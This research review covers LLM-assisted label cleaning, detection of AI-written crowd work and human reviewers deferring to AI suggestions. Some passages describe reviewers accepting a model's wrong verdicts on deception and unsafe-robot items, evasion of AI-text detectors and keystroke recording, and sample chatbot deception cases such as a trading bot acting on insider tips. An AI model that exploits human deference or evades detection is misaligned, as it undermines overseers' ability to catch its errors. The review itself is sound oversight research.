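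The experts agreed with each other 76% of the time before they talked and 93% afterwards. Of the verdicts they changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had spotted a problem that the other had overlooked. A single expert reviewing the flags would have missed some of these errors.

### How much better the models look after correction

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. The paper's statement that models may perform up to 15% better refers to a relative increase in a different score. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and it dropped from second to eighth place among nine models. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the faulty labels to call too many texts inconsistent.

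Much of GPT-4's improvement is probably real, since the experts didn't know what the models had answered. But the procedure could only raise the two models' scores. There were two possible labels, so every correction replaced the original label with the models' answer. The experts never reviewed the 458 items on which the models and the original label agreed. If both were wrong, the label and the models' answer still counted as correct.

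By the counts above, the models' combined answers matched 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. If 5% of the unreviewed labels were also wrong, the models' true accuracy would be about 81%, and the share of wrong labels would be 17% rather than 13%. The experts could have estimated the error rate among the unreviewed labels by checking a random sample of them.

The researchers also tried cleaning training data without any human review. When the models confidently rejected a label, they either deleted the item or switched its label. This improved a fine-tuned model's score by up to 4%, while making the same changes to randomly chosen items didn't help. At high confidence, switching worked better than deleting, perhaps because it kept all the data. The gain may be somewhat overstated, since the test used the corrected labels, which are biased towards the answers of the same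 two models.

This approach is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Labelling all 640 items with one GPT-4 prompt cost about $4.50. The researchers also paid online workers $572 for 1,200 annotations, and had to reject almost half of the submissions.

### Two logic datasets with errors in 42% of items

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) began by having people, rather than models, look for wrong labels. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check whether a conclusion follows. For example, MALLS paired "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" with a formula meaning the reverse, that a relaxing vacation always includes both.

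Two reviewers with mathematical training examined 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. Each reviewed half the items and then checked the other's half. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of FOLIO items and 42% of MALLS items. GPT-4 had generated the MALLS formulas, but the dataset's creators said people had checked its test items.

The FOLIO percentage depends on what counts as an item. Each item is a story of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole item count as wrong. If each wrong item had only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong, which is still a lot for a standard test set.

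The researchers then tested three models on translating the sentences into logic. Accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected data. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO. The reviewers hadn't seen these models' answers, so this test avoids the bias in the factual consistency study. However, each model was given a list of the symbols it could use and their meanings, and the researchers had corrected these lists too. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than fairer scoring.

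The researchers used the corrected formulas as a reference to measure how much work a model would have saved. The model receives a sentence and its formula, outputs "yes", "no" or "?", and generates a new formula unless the output is "yes". A person reviews the "?" items first, then the "no" items, then the "yes" items. With Gemma, the FOLIO data reached 90% accuracy after a person had reviewed 20% of the items, and MALLS after 5%. Reviewing the original items in random order would have required checking 76% of them.

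Most of the accuracy gain on MALLS comes from the model's own corrections rather than from its choice of which items a person reviews. Accuracy rose 32 points from 58%. A person who reviews 5% of the items can add at most 5 points, so the model's new formulas must account for at least 27. On FOLIO, they account for at least 12.5 of the 32.5 points gained.

This works because Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. More than 97% of the formulas in its "yes" group were correct. When the researchers ran the procedure on 213 correct formulas, it introduced errors into up to 5% of them. Brunello and colleagues recommend checking a small sample before relying on the procedure with a new dataset or model.

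The simulation also assumed a reviewer who never makes a mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of label errors in image datasets, tested one human reviewer on items whose true labels were known. The reviewer never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If such a reviewer finds errors in 10% of a dataset, the true rate is about 0.10 / 0.71 = 14%. The 29% figure comes from one person and one kind of task, but it suggests that human review can miss many errors even when it raises no false alarms.

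### Chest scan labels

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, examined CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans. Its labels record which of 18 abnormalities each scan shows, according to the radiologist's written report. GPT-5.4 relabeled 24,434 reports, and its labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones.

Agreement was well below the overall figure in one category, lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4% with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31. This category accounted for about a third of all disagreements. Radiologists reviewed 100 of the lymphadenopathy disagreements and supported GPT-5.4 in 91 cases and the existing label in 8, and found both acceptable in 1. In 100 disagreements from the other categories, they supported GPT-5.4 in 72 and the existing label in 25, and found both acceptable in 3.

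Many of the lymphadenopathy labels seem to have gone wrong because the dataset counted small lymph nodes as abnormal even when the report didn't call them enlarged. A clearer definition could fix many such labels at once, which is more useful than a list of individual errors. GPT-5.4 was also following a definition that the researchers chose, with rules such as counting a "possible" abnormality as present.

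Unlike Nahum and colleagues, the researchers also checked labels on which the model and the dataset agreed. Radiologists annotated 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 abnormalities. The existing labels were 97.6% accurate, GPT-5.4's were 98.4% accurate, and those from a majority vote of three models were 98.6% accurate, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5.4 was right in most of its disagreements with the dataset, but there were few disagreements outside lymphadenopathy, so replacing all the labels would improve the dataset only modestly.

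The radiologists compared the labels with the reports, not with the scans. If the original report missed a tumour, the dataset's label, the model's answer and the reviewers' judgement would all be "no tumour".

### Telling an error from a disagreement

Some labels are disputed because the item has more than one reasonable answer. Brunello and colleagues found that 51% of the MALLS sentences were ambiguous, such as "Some pets are not mammals", which could mean at least one pet or at least two. They recorded ambiguity separately from error and noted which reading they had adopted, so a developer can leave these sentences out. Gemma was 93.9% accurate on the unambiguous MALLS sentences, compared with 86.0% on all of them.

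In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to help separate wrong labels from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 items by whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason supported its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason.

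In one example, the text read that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price, and both stood by that reason. A third answered "contradicts" because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reason. The fourth answered "follows", but all four annotators rejected the reason for it. The procedure therefore kept "neither" and marked the other two labels as errors.

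The annotators later judged 129 of the 878 different labels across the items (15%) to be errors. The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement was legitimate.

This test is sensible because it doesn't assume the minority is wrong, but it depends on annotators noticing and admitting their mistakes. An annotator who misreads a sentence the same way twice will keep the wrong label. Another may drop a defensible label after reading the others' reasons. In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators accepted the reason for "contradicts", although the annotator who wrote it rejected it. If the researchers had followed the other annotators' judgement, they would have kept that label.

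Weber-Genzel and colleagues then had GPT-4 score the annotators' reasons and ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. Of the top 100 labels, 46 were errors. About 15 would be expected by chance, and a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements found 47. Over the full ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than people. Almost all of the labels it wrongly placed in the top 100 belonged to items with several valid labels. A developer who deleted every label GPT-4 flagged as suspicious would therefore have removed many legitimate minority answers along with the errors.

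The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, which is too slow for a large dataset. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds, first to write reasons for each possible label and then to score them. The models found a reason for nearly every label of every item, whereas people had supported an average of 1.76 of the three labels. Scoring removed some of the weak reasons, but only 31 of the best version's top 100 candidates were real errors. GPT-4 had done better with reasons written by people, perhaps because a person's reason can reveal that they misread the item, and a model inventing a plausible reason would not reproduce the misreading.

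Zuo and colleagues trained small models on the human labels after removing suspected errors, then compared the models' predictions with the answers of 100 online workers per item. Removing errors that models had flagged raised the F1 score, while removing errors that annotators had admitted lowered it. They conclude that the models' flags were more useful for training. But a measure that compares the full spread of answers mostly got worse with either kind of removal.

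Neither measure can show for certain which labels were errors. The 100 workers' answers include careless mistakes as well as reasonable disagreement, so a model may match them less well once it stops making a common mistake. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could marginalise minority views, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review instead of deleting them.

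## Detecting careless and AI-written submissions

A company that pays for human annotations also needs to know whether a person did the work. An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answer may submit something correct, so a search for wrong labels won't find it. The answer is still a poor substitute for a person's if the company wanted to learn how people write or what they prefer.

Ordinary quality checks may even favour AI-written submissions. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to summarise medical abstracts. Summaries that looked AI-written kept more of the important keywords than the others (40% versus 31%), but were also much more similar to one another.

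### Signals of low effort

Companies and researchers look for five main signs that an annotator made little effort or used a chatbot. Only some of these signs require a language model to detect.

| Signal | Example | Does it need a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Predictable wording, or text close to a chatbot's answer | Usually |
| Typing and pasting | A long answer with very few keystrokes | No |
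| Nonsense | "Traffic jam" as an answer about data policies | Often, because simple code can't tell whether an answer fits the question |
| Speed | An answer that arrives before anyone could have read the question | No |
| Contradictions | More years at an address than the person has been alive | Only for contradictions between written answers |

Some text detectors measure perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts each next word. Chatbots tend to write predictable text, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, instead had language models answer survey questions in advance, then measured how closely each person's answer resembled the prepared ones. This also exposed irrelevant answers, which resembled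 none of the prepared ones. For example, one participant had submitted a chatbot's reply that began "I'd be glad to assist" and asked what the question was.

Behavioural checks use code on the web page to record what people do while they answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged people who either copied at least ten words of a survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted text at least once per open question. One participant's pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's website. The participant deleted those words before submitting, but the code had already recorded them.

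Researchers often treat fast completion as a sign of AI use, but it is a weak one. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written answers in their own crowdsourced data. Of these 44, 64% cited unusually fast completion as a sign, the same share cited writing style, and only 11% used an automated detector. Yet the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than everyone else, with a median of 607 seconds compared with 372, though this difference could be due to chance. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, people who admitted using a language model finished 22% sooner, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers made copying difficult.

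Simple arithmetic can reveal contradictions between numeric answers. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests comparing people's age with how long they have lived at their current address. Such checks can catch people who use a chatbot for the written answers and click through the rest. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple multiple-choice question about the instructions correctly, compared with 91% of the others. All the chatbots the researchers tried got it right, so many of the suspected users probably answered it themselves without reading.

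### How often crowd workers use language models

Veselovsky and colleagues first gave the summarising task to 161 workers on Prolific without mentioning AI. Using a classifier trained on summaries from before ChatGPT and on AI-written ones, they estimated that 33–35% of the summaries were AI-written. The classifier didn't use pasting data, but it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and only 9% of the rest, which makes the estimate more credible.

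In a second experiment, the researchers divided 720 workers among nine combinations of requests and obstacles. With no restrictions, estimated language model use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made no clear difference. Images are less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read them.

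These measures had drawbacks. Workers who were directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the important keywords, even among summaries that seemed human-written. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signals for detecting workers who use AI anyway.

Measurements from 2025 are lower for Prolific, at least for surveys. Xu and Malkin suspected four of the 50 participants (8%) in a five-minute survey there, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that, despite deterrents, about 9% of 928 participants submitted text that didn't match their keystrokes.

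The problem looks far worse on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site. Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of participants who took the same survey there of using AI. When they disabled copy and paste for another group, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. But 29% of that group gave irrelevant or one-word answers, and 14% left no keystroke record, possibly because they had disabled the recording code. Looking only at the fall in AI use would therefore overstate the improvement.

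About a third of the Prolific participants in a survey described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business said they had used language models for open-ended questions, which is compatible with 8–9% using one in any particular survey if most do so only occasionally. Their most common reason was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, so some flagged answers contain a person's real opinion in a chatbot's words. This is less of a problem for someone studying opinions than for someone collecting examples of human writing.

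AI agents that complete a whole survey unaided seem much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that looked for them using a tool developed by Prolific, which also funded the study. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. When the researchers tested it on surveys whose origin they knew, it correctly classified all 125 completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. With 124 human surveys, the test can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has studied such agents, objected that outside researchers can't test the tool.

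### How well text detectors work

Appen, a company that sells annotated data, tested AI-text detectors on writing by its own workers. For *Navigating the AI Detection Landscape* (2024), 24 contributors produced 302 texts without help and 334 with AI tools. All four detectors in the results wrongly flagged more than 10% of the human texts as AI-written.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
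|---|---:|---:|
| Sapling | 67% | 90% |
| GPTZero, by sentence | 26% | 66% |
| GPTZero, whole document | 73% | 91% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 16% | 21% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but here it also made the detectors miss most of the AI texts. When Appen required a false alarm rate below 9%, Sapling caught only 5% of the AI texts, and the other two detectors that could meet the requirement caught 15%.

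Commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and CVs, and on a matching set written by each of four language models. The table shows the results when passages scoring 0.5 or more were counted as AI-written.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, depending on the model |
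|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa, an open-source detector | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa detects nearly all AI-written text only because it flags nearly everything, including human-written text. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate.

Detecting AI text in annotations is harder than this test in some ways. Annotators often explain a rating in only a sentence or two, and on passages under 50 words the false alarm rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in the worst genre. People can also disguise AI text. When Jabarian and Imas ran it through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, GPTZero missed about half or more of it in most genres, while Pangram still caught most of it. Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026 and found that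 Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 10% of AI passages that imitated a particular author's style.

A company that wants to forbid even light AI editing would have to accept more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Pangram wrongly flagged many more when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label, for partly AI-written text, as AI use. The same change made little difference for GPTZero, but its false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers also accepted less confident labels.

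Asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-written works badly. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four surveys from 2021, when hardly any answers could have been AI-written. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 6% of answers on average, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the more capable models, flagged over 40%. In three surveys from 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 31%. Nobody knows which of those answers were AI-written, so the researchers couldn't measure what share of AI answers each model missed.

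Comparing answers with ones prepared in advance produced far fewer false alarms. At the strictest similarity threshold, this method flagged 0.16% of the earlier answers and 2.1% of the later ones. But if close to 31% of the later answers were AI-written, it missed most of them.

### Recording how people type

After text detectors gave disappointing results, Appen built a model that detects AI use from writers' behaviour instead. In *Boosting Data Quality with Appen's Human-centric AI Detector Model*, Desthuilliers (2024) explains that people who write their own answers may type in bursts, go back to revise, or get distracted and leave the page, while those who use AI may paste in a finished answer or retype it word for word. On Appen's test data, the model caught 91% of AI-written texts with an 11% false alarm rate, or 88% with a 7% false alarm rate.

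That was much better than the text detectors Appen had tried, but the test may have been too easy. Appen had told people to use AI, so they had no reason to hide it. The data also came from only 24 people, and Appen doesn't say whether it tested the model on people whose typing it hadn't seen in training. Even if the model's 88% recall and 7% false alarm rate hold in real work, only 55% of the submissions it flags would be AI-written when 9% of all submissions are.

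Prolific offers a similar check, based on more than 15 behaviours such as pasting and switching tabs. Prolific reports 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false alarm rate in its own tests, which implies that at least about 30% of the test submissions used AI. If only 9% of submissions used AI, the same false alarm rate would limit precision to at most about 94%, which would still be good.

Newer AI tools may make these checks less useful. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had AI agents fill out their survey in a web browser. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the usual check caught it, but Claude's entered text without producing paste events or keystrokes, though the missing keystrokes were themselves a clue. Asking about AI use also worked surprisingly well, as the two agents reported it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Google's Gemini agent refused to complete any surveys.

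### Non-native writers

Text detectors have often wrongly flagged the work of people writing in a second language. In a 2023 experiment described in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, and all seven flagged 18. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them.

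*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this experiment, links the errors to perplexity. The essays that every detector flagged had more predictable wording than the rest. The detectors correctly classified almost all essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, but made many more mistakes after ChatGPT simplified the wording of those essays.

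The best commercial detectors have probably fixed most of this problem, though much of the evidence comes from their makers. Pangram reports that it wrongly flags 0.02% of non-native texts of at least 300 words, compared with 1.4% for Turnitin on the same data. Pangram also cites GPTZero's own figure of 1.1% on the TOEFL essays, with another 6.6% labelled as possible AI content. Those essays have been a well-known test since 2023, so developers have had time to make sure their detectors pass it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems in which English learners' essays were still labelled as AI-written more often.

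Free detectors can still fail badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on more than 100,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT was widely available. The detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from using the same threshold for every detector. The study included no AI-written texts, so a detector with few false alarms might also catch little AI writing. It also had no documents by native speakers for comparison.

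The same study shows that edits that reduce false alarms from one detector can increase them from another. After professional editors improved the documents, one detector's false alarm rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 20% to 27%.

### Appen's three-submission rule

Since even a good detector makes mistakes, Appen doesn't act on a single flag. Desthuilliers (2025), in *AI Detector*, describes a rule based on Appen's behavioural model. If three submissions from the same contributor each score at least 92% likely to be AI-written, Appen flags the contributor and all three submissions, and a project manager decides what to do. Desthuilliers gives a 99% probability that one of the three is AI-written, while Appen's *Guide to: AI Detector*, the current instructions for customers, gives 99.9%.

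The higher figure is what one would get by treating the three scores as independent. Each submission then has at most an 8% chance of being human, and the chance that all three are human is

0.08³ = 0.000512, or about 0.05%.

But the scores come from one person, whose habits change little. Suppose an annotator drafts every answer in a word processor and pastes it in. If the detector wrongly flags this as AI use once, it will probably do so again, so the second and third flags add little evidence. Xu and Malkin acknowledge that their pasting rule could wrongly flag such people, though they think few participants work this way.

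Let q be the chance that a person's next high-scoring submission is human-written, given that their earlier ones were. The chance that all three are human-written is then 0.08 × q × q.

| Chance that the next one is human too (q) | Chance that all three are human |
|---:|---:|
| 8% (independent scores) | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 8% |

In the last row, three flags provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a false accusation is about 160 times the figure calculated by assuming the flags are independent. The value of q is unknown, but it is very likely above 8%.

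A person's writing style can likewise cause a text detector to make repeated errors. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite two writers who tested several popular detectors on their own work and got far more false alarms than the makers advertised. In Chambers and Kelley's own study, an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of other posts. The difference is small on average, but a detector could still flag a few people again and again.

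Even if the scores were independent, Appen's 99.9% would be only the probability that at least one of the three submissions is AI-written. The probability that all three are AI-written could be as low as 0.92³ = 78%, so a manager who rejects all three may be rejecting honest work.

The 92% score may also be too high for ordinary work. In Appen's 2024 test, 53% of the texts were AI-written. If Appen set its scores using similar data, then in a project where 9% of submissions are AI-written, a submission with a 92% score would have only about a 51% chance of being AI-written.

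Honest contributors who submit more work are more likely to collect three false flags. Suppose each submission from an honest contributor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly getting a high score. The chance of at least three such scores is about 0.01% after 10 submissions, 8% after 100 and 58% after 300. Appen's report to the customer lists how many submissions each contributor made, so a careful manager can treat three flags out of 300 differently from three out of five.

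### What a false flag costs

Researchers often penalise workers on weak evidence. Forty-four researchers told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI-written answers. Of these, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers, 16% withheld payment and 30% took no action.

Prolific has the clearest published procedure. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, a flagged participant first gets a warning, and repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies. Support staff can't lift or shorten the ban. If a researcher rejects the work, the participant can ask for a review and then use Prolific's dispute process. Prolific puts an account on hold because of these flags only after a staff member has reviewed the case.

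Even Prolific's 0.6% false alarm rate can affect many people. If errors were random, an honest participant who took 100 studies with the check would have about a 45% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors instead mostly affect people with unusual working habits, fewer people get flagged, but they are more likely to be flagged repeatedly and banned.

Annotators elsewhere may have less protection. Appen wrote in 2024 that people wrongly flagged by a detector have "limited or no means to challenge this prediction". Its current guide has instructions for customers to download reports on flagged contributors but describes no way for those contributors to appeal.

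AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an annotator in India who had earned about $20–30 on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach, paid nothing, and never gave the annotator a proper reply. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that this has happened to hundreds of people. Neither source says that an AI detector was responsible, but a false flag from one would be just as hard to contest under those conditions.

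People who use AI already adapt to the checks. Some of Xu and Malkin's participants appear to have disabled the code that recorded their typing. In Veselovsky and colleagues' second experiment, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. Neither study measured whether honest annotators also change how they write to avoid being flagged. The TOEFL experiment suggests that detection could give some of them a reason to use AI, since a non-native writer could have used ChatGPT to reduce the risk of a false accusation from one of those older detectors.

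## What reviewers do when the checking model is wrong

A checking model's mistake does little harm if the reviewer notices it and dismisses the false flag or finds the missed error. But the reviewer may instead defer to the model and accept a wrong verdict when their own judgement would have been right. Neither OpenAI's re-review of "flawless" answers nor Meta's study of MILO measured this deference directly, which would have required comparing people who saw the model's verdict with people who didn't on the items the model got wrong.

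### Separate scores for the model's right and wrong answers

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made this comparison with 416 people, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets with known answers. Many of the tasks resemble annotation, such as choosing which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred or deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive.

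One group worked alone. A second group saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. A third group worked with Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the person. Three people judged every item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

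The researchers then calculated two accuracy figures for the committees:

q₀ = P(committee is right, given that the model is wrong)

q₁ = P(committee is right, given that the model is right).

The first shows how often people would correct the model, and the second how often they would agree with it when they should. If the model is right on a share p of the items, the committees' overall accuracy is

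(1 − p) × q₀ + p × q₁.

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when reviewers correct far fewer of the model's mistakes, as long as they also reject fewer of its right answers.

This is roughly what happened with Sonnet. Committees were right on 62.5% of items without its suggestions and 61.7% with them, so the suggestions seemed to make almost no difference overall. But the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items it got right. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and Gemini on 63.4%, which gives the following counts.

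| Committees' right answers per 1,000 items | Sonnet: alone → with help | Gemini: alone → with help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items the model got wrong | 127 → 71 | 133 → 80 |
| Items the model got right | 498 → 546 | 492 → 565 |
| All items | 625 → 617 | 625 → 645 |

With Sonnet's help, committees lost about 56 corrections and gained about 48 right answers. With Gemini's help, they lost about 53 corrections and gained about 73 right answers, so their overall accuracy improved even though they corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes. Gemini's help might suit a company that only wanted more right answers, but help from either model would leave a company worse off if it employed reviewers to catch the model's mistakes.

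Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so one group may have been more skilled or careful than another. But a more skilled group would probably do better on both kinds of item. With both models, accuracy fell on one kind and rose on the other, which deference explains more easily than a difference in skill does. Each form of help came from a different model, so the study can't show which form was better.

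The model answers used for scoring also weren't always the advice that people saw. On two datasets of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. On one, committees' accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions. Sonnet with search had answered about four-fifths of those questions correctly, so some of the drop must have come from questions counted as ones the model got right. Good advice may therefore help people more than the 7.3-point gain suggests.

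### How the suggestions misled people

In one item, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their "demographic trend". The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The dataset labels this reply deceptive, and all three reviewers who worked alone agreed. The three who had Sonnet's help saw one argument that the chatbot had truthfully admitted it didn't know, and another that its earlier answer had implied a guess. Two of those three chose the first argument.

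People often missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% of the time on the choice between two replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so choosing at random would have been right about half the time. People didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked first, so the ranking can't have influenced them directly. The wrong answer may have come with a more persuasive reason.

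Gemini's smaller questions could also push people towards a conclusion. In one comparison of two replies, Gemini generated a question about which offered the more "empathetic and detailed validation", then filled in B for both that question and the overall choice. All three people who had its help chose B, while all three who worked alone chose A, which the user had also preferred. A single user's preference is a weak gold label, especially as the people judging the replies hadn't seen the earlier conversation, but the difference in their answers still shows that the questions mattered. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in most sessions, so people were mainly reviewing its work.

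*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues from the same research programme, found that splitting up a question can lose its point. When the task was to decide whether a chatbot was being deceptive, the model produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice. People using these questions got none of the deception items right.

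Xu and colleagues also showed people a model's two most likely answers on items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Working alone, people got only 28% of the questions the model got wrong right, so they had few correct answers to change, which may be why their accuracy didn't fall as it did with Sonnet's suggestions.

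Deference can also change which kind of mistake people make. For one of their datasets, Shi and colleagues asked people whether a household robot should carry out a plan. On detailed unsafe plans, committees were right 89.7% of the time without AI help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they became more accurate on safe plans. A developer who counted all mistakes equally could miss that people were approving more of the unsafe plans.

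### Choosing between the human and the model

Because people and models make different mistakes, a company could collect their answers separately and choose between them. The possible gain from choosing well is called complementarity. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and committees working alone were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would give 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with people could also gain more than pairing it with Gemini. On the items held back for testing, perfect choices would reach 79.1% with people and 74.9% with Gemini.

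Shi and colleagues gained almost nothing by using confidence to choose between human and model answers. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. For each, they picked the rule that did best on the test items, which favours the method. Even so, the results averaged 0.3 points below those from the human or model answers alone, whichever were better.

A rule has to identify the right items to hand to people. Out of 1,000 items, switching from Sonnet's answer to the committee's would fix 127 and spoil 155. A rule that switches 60% of the 127 and 45% of the 155 would fix about 76 answers and spoil about 70, so accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points. To gain much more, the rule would need a signal that separates the two groups far better.

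Confidence did not reliably show which answers were wrong. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement within a human committee. Chance would be 50%. The researchers also adjusted the confidence scores so that, for example, answers given 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. This adjustment mostly leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it does little to show which answers are wrong.

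The model was also very confident in some of its mistakes. On unsafe robot tasks, a rule based on the consistency of Sonnet's answers missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer five times out of five. Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different model. Their best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for their study to distinguish from zero. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

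Even a good rule for sending items to people can fail if they have already seen the model's answer. In one item, a trading chatbot had bought shares after getting inside information and then mentioned the tip in its report to a manager. Sonnet wrongly labeled the report deceptive, but its confidence was low enough that the researchers' rule would have sent the item to people. The three people working alone all answered correctly, while the three who had seen Sonnet's suggestions all gave its wrong answer. The second group was less confident on average, so they seem to have deferred to Sonnet despite having doubts.

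### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants to test whether people are less likely to correct a model when doing so takes extra effort. This design gives better evidence of cause and effect than an observational study would. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures were labelled as AI-generated, but the researchers had chosen them to control the errors.

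Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions than the other half and accepted more of the wrong ones. An annotation form that lets reviewers accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it could have the same effect.

However, the participants who had to supply corrections also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no clear difference in a statistical model that accounted for variation between participants. Some of them may have realized that the suggestion was right while looking for the correct figure. Without the requirement, reviewers would therefore catch more errors but also spoil more good annotations.

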